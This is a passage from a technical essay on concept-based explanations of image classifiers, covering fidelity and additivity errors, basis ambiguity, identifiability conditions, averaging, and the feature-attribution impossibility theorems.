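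A bound this loose is little use for certifying an explanation, especially since anyone who can calculate it can also run the head on the reconstructed activations and measure the fidelity error directly. The bound does give a reason why lowering the reconstruction error tends to reduce the fidelity error.

New heads, fitted to the concept values to estimate model completeness, reduced the error by at most about 9% compared with the decoder and original head. They didn't reduce it at all for k-means after averaging, because its concept values contain little information beyond which cluster a picture belongs to, and the decoded head already returned the average output for each cluster. Most of the lost information therefore seems to be missing from the concept values, although a better head might recover more of it.

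With the four affine decoders, the contributions added up to the reconstructed score to within 0.00002, but they missed the original score by about 6, which is the fidelity error. An error of 6 in one class score, with the others unchanged, changes the odds of that class by a factor of about 400. This was a hard test, since at most 50 concepts had to serve all 1,000 classes, while ICE and CRAFT find separate concepts for each class. Still, the difference between the two errors is a good reason to check whether a sum refers to the original score or the reconstructed one.

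With the nonlinear decoder, additivity errors reached 0.25 for gradient-times-input, 3.5 for insertion and 4.5 for occlusion. The bound on the attribution error was between about 1,700 and 2,700, two to three orders of magnitude above the actual errors. The curvature theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because the decoder contains ReLU units, which make its slopes jump, so no finite M exists. The researchers estimated M from sampled pairs of nearby points.

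Using more concepts lowered the fidelity error but barely changed the attribution error for insertion. For occlusion, the attribution error fell below the fidelity error because the fidelity and additivity errors partly cancelled, so a small attribution error does not imply that the other two are small.

### Other bases with the same sum

A set of concepts could pass all of these tests and still be the wrong set. Suppose the columns of a matrix D are the concept directions and v contains the concept values, so the decoded activation is Dv. For any invertible matrix T, take the new directions DT⁻¹ and the new values Tv. Then

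(DT⁻¹)(Tv) = Dv.

The decoded activation and every class score are the same, and only the division into concepts has changed. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) describes the same ambiguity for concepts in an unobserved space underlying the data, where transforming both the space and a concept's direction leaves the concept's value unchanged.

In the toy classifier, an analyst could keep stripes and brown but replace the grass direction with (1, 1, 3). A discovery method might well find this direction if most of the zebras in its images stood on grass.

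| Concepts | Contributions, photo 1 | Contributions, photo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Three channels | 2, 11, 0 | 2.2, 4.8, 0 |
| Stripes, brown, grass | 14, −1, 0 | 10, −3, 0 |
| Stripes, brown, (1, 1, 3) | 11.2, −0.8, 2.6 | 10, −3, 0 |
| Total in every case | 13 | 7 |

The first photograph has grass in it and the second has none. Anyone who named the new direction after its example pictures would call it "grass" and conclude that grass adds 2.6 to the first zebra score. This mistake can't be detected from the total. Reconstruction, fidelity and weight completeness stay the same, and so does model completeness, because a function of the new values can start by inverting T.

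For a single input whose contributions have a nonzero total, any list of numbers with that total, one for each dimension, is the list of contributions in some basis. The class weights fix only one number for each part of the activation, so the values in the remaining dimensions can be chosen to make the parts independent and add up to the activation. Using the same basis for every input rules out many of these choices but, as the table shows, not all.

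MCD avoids part of the problem, because only changes that mix different subspaces affect its contributions. The other methods narrow the choice with additional requirements. NMF excludes negative entries, PCA requires perpendicular directions, and sparse autoencoders favour few active features. These requirements determine which concepts each method selects, but the sums cannot show whether those concepts are meaningful.

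### When the data single out one basis

In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) show when a discovery method is certain to find the right directions. They assume that a fixed number of components, such as a bird's wingspan and beak length, generated the images, and that the network's activations are an invertible linear mixture of these components. A method identifies the components if each direction it returns reads out exactly one of them, in any order and at any scale. The scale doesn't affect a concept's contribution, because doubling the concept's values halves its weight.

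PCA passes this test if the components are uncorrelated, have different variances and lie along perpendicular directions. Independent component analysis (ICA), which searches for statistically independent values, doesn't need perpendicular directions, but the components must be independent and at most one can be Gaussian. Two independent Gaussian components with equal variance form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so ICA can't identify the original axes from the data.

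Near-ties in variance would cause similar trouble for PCA in practice. They may be one reason its directions varied so much between subsets of pictures when Fel and colleagues compared it with NMF and k-means.

Real concepts are often correlated. Leemann and colleagues give the example of a ResNet50 that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. Most jack-o'-lantern pictures have dark backgrounds, and a concept explanation attributed the mistake to "darkness". If the method had mixed darkness with other properties of the lanterns, the explanation could have identified the wrong cause.

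For such cases, they use the pixels as well as the activations. If small changes in different components affect different pixels, as with the colours of a bird's wing and head, then the right directions are those whose gradients fall on separate pixels. This identifies even correlated and Gaussian components, provided that the network ignores changes unrelated to any component. A less strict version only requires the effects on the pixels to be perpendicular. In their experiments, these methods matched the known components up to 29% better than competing methods did.

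The proofs are about the components that generated the data, which needn't be the concepts a network relies on. Vielhaben and colleagues leave such requirements out of MCD for this reason. If a method provably recovers wingspan from the activations, then wingspan is encoded there, but how much it contributes to a prediction depends on the head.

### What averaging keeps and what it loses

If the contributions and the bias add up exactly to the class score for every picture, then the average contributions and the bias add up to the average score. This makes it easy to turn local explanations into a global one, but contributions with opposite signs can cancel in the average, as they may for a multi-dimensional concept such as "coat".

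If the coat contributes 13 to one zebra score and −3 to another, its average contribution is 5 and its average size, ignoring sign, is 8. The 5 is used in the sum that gives the average score, and the 8 measures how much the coat typically mattered. No single number does both, so a global explanation should report the spread of a contribution along with its average. This problem doesn't arise with ICE, because its contributions keep the same sign throughout a class.

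Errors of opposite sign also cancel in an average over the class, as they did for photographs A and B. The root mean square of those errors is still 1.8, so the fidelity error of Kůr and colleagues detects local errors that the average would miss.

### Do the impossibility theorems apply to concepts?

Even a complete attribution can be useless for predicting what a model will do. Some complete methods, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, are also linear, meaning that if a model is a sum of simpler models, its attributions are the sums of theirs. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for moderately rich classes of models, which easily include neural networks, complete and linear methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

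A one-feature example shows how this can happen. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Model P outputs the value of the feature. Model Q's output rises from 0 to 2 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 1 as the feature reaches 1. Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both. Yet increasing the feature slightly would raise P's output and lower Q's. Someone who sees only the attribution must answer "raise" equally often for both models. If they are right about P 70% of the time, they are right about Q 30% of the time, an average of 50%.

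An affine head can't behave like Q. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their result doesn't apply to linear models, because complete and linear attributions recover them exactly. In the ICE example, the zebra coat has an average coefficient of 5 and contributes 13, so its weight is 13/5 = 2.6. Raising the coefficient to 6 must add 2.6 to the score, whatever the other concepts' coefficients are. So the theorems don't count against concept contributions when the class scores come from a linear head.

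The contribution of a multi-dimensional concept such as "coat" doesn't by itself show the effect of a particular change, such as a browner coat. An analyst can find that effect from the class weights within the concept's subspace.

Class probabilities are not linear in the concept values, even when the scores are. Suppose a classifier has three classes and a single concept, stripes, with value s. The scores are 0 for "horse", s for "okapi" (an animal with striped legs) and 2s − 4 for "zebra". As s increases, "okapi" becomes more likely than "horse" when s passes 0, and "zebra" becomes more likely than "okapi" when s passes 4.

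| Stripes value | Okapi score | Okapi probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.50 |

For a picture with a stripes value of 4, stripes contribute 4 to the okapi score. Their complete attribution for the okapi probability, from a baseline of zero, is exactly 0. Stripes therefore get the same attribution as an irrelevant concept would, even though a few more stripes would make "okapi" much less likely.

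The theorems can also apply to the nonlinear layers on either side of the concepts. Integrated gradients can trace a concept's value back to the pixels with a complete attribution, but the layers in between are far from linear, so the heatmap may not show what would happen if someone edited those pixels. The same problem arises with ICS or sparse features at an early layer followed by a nonlinear head. Attribution graphs avoid it for one prompt by freezing the nonlinear parts, but predictions about larger changes have to be tested on the original model, as Ameisen and colleagues did.

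*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the result of Bilodeau and colleagues is unsurprising, because nobody should expect a linear summary to capture a model with very many linear pieces. It instead proves that standard attributions can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and shows that attributions to whole groups can succeed where attributions to individual features fail. A concept that combines several directions is also a group, so grouping may help with nonlinear heads too. But grouping doesn't solve the problem of interactions between groups, such as the product of two concept values.

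*Feature Attribution from First Principles* drops completeness as a general requirement, calling it overly restrictive, and keeps only linearity. It starts with functions that are 1 inside a region and 0 outside, because it is easy to agree on a sensible explanation for them. It then explains a complicated model by adding up the explanations of many such functions. For a nonlinear head, the main choice is then how to explain these simple functions, and people can inspect that choice. There is less reason to give up completeness with an affine head, because the weights already determine both the sum and the effect of changing any concept value.
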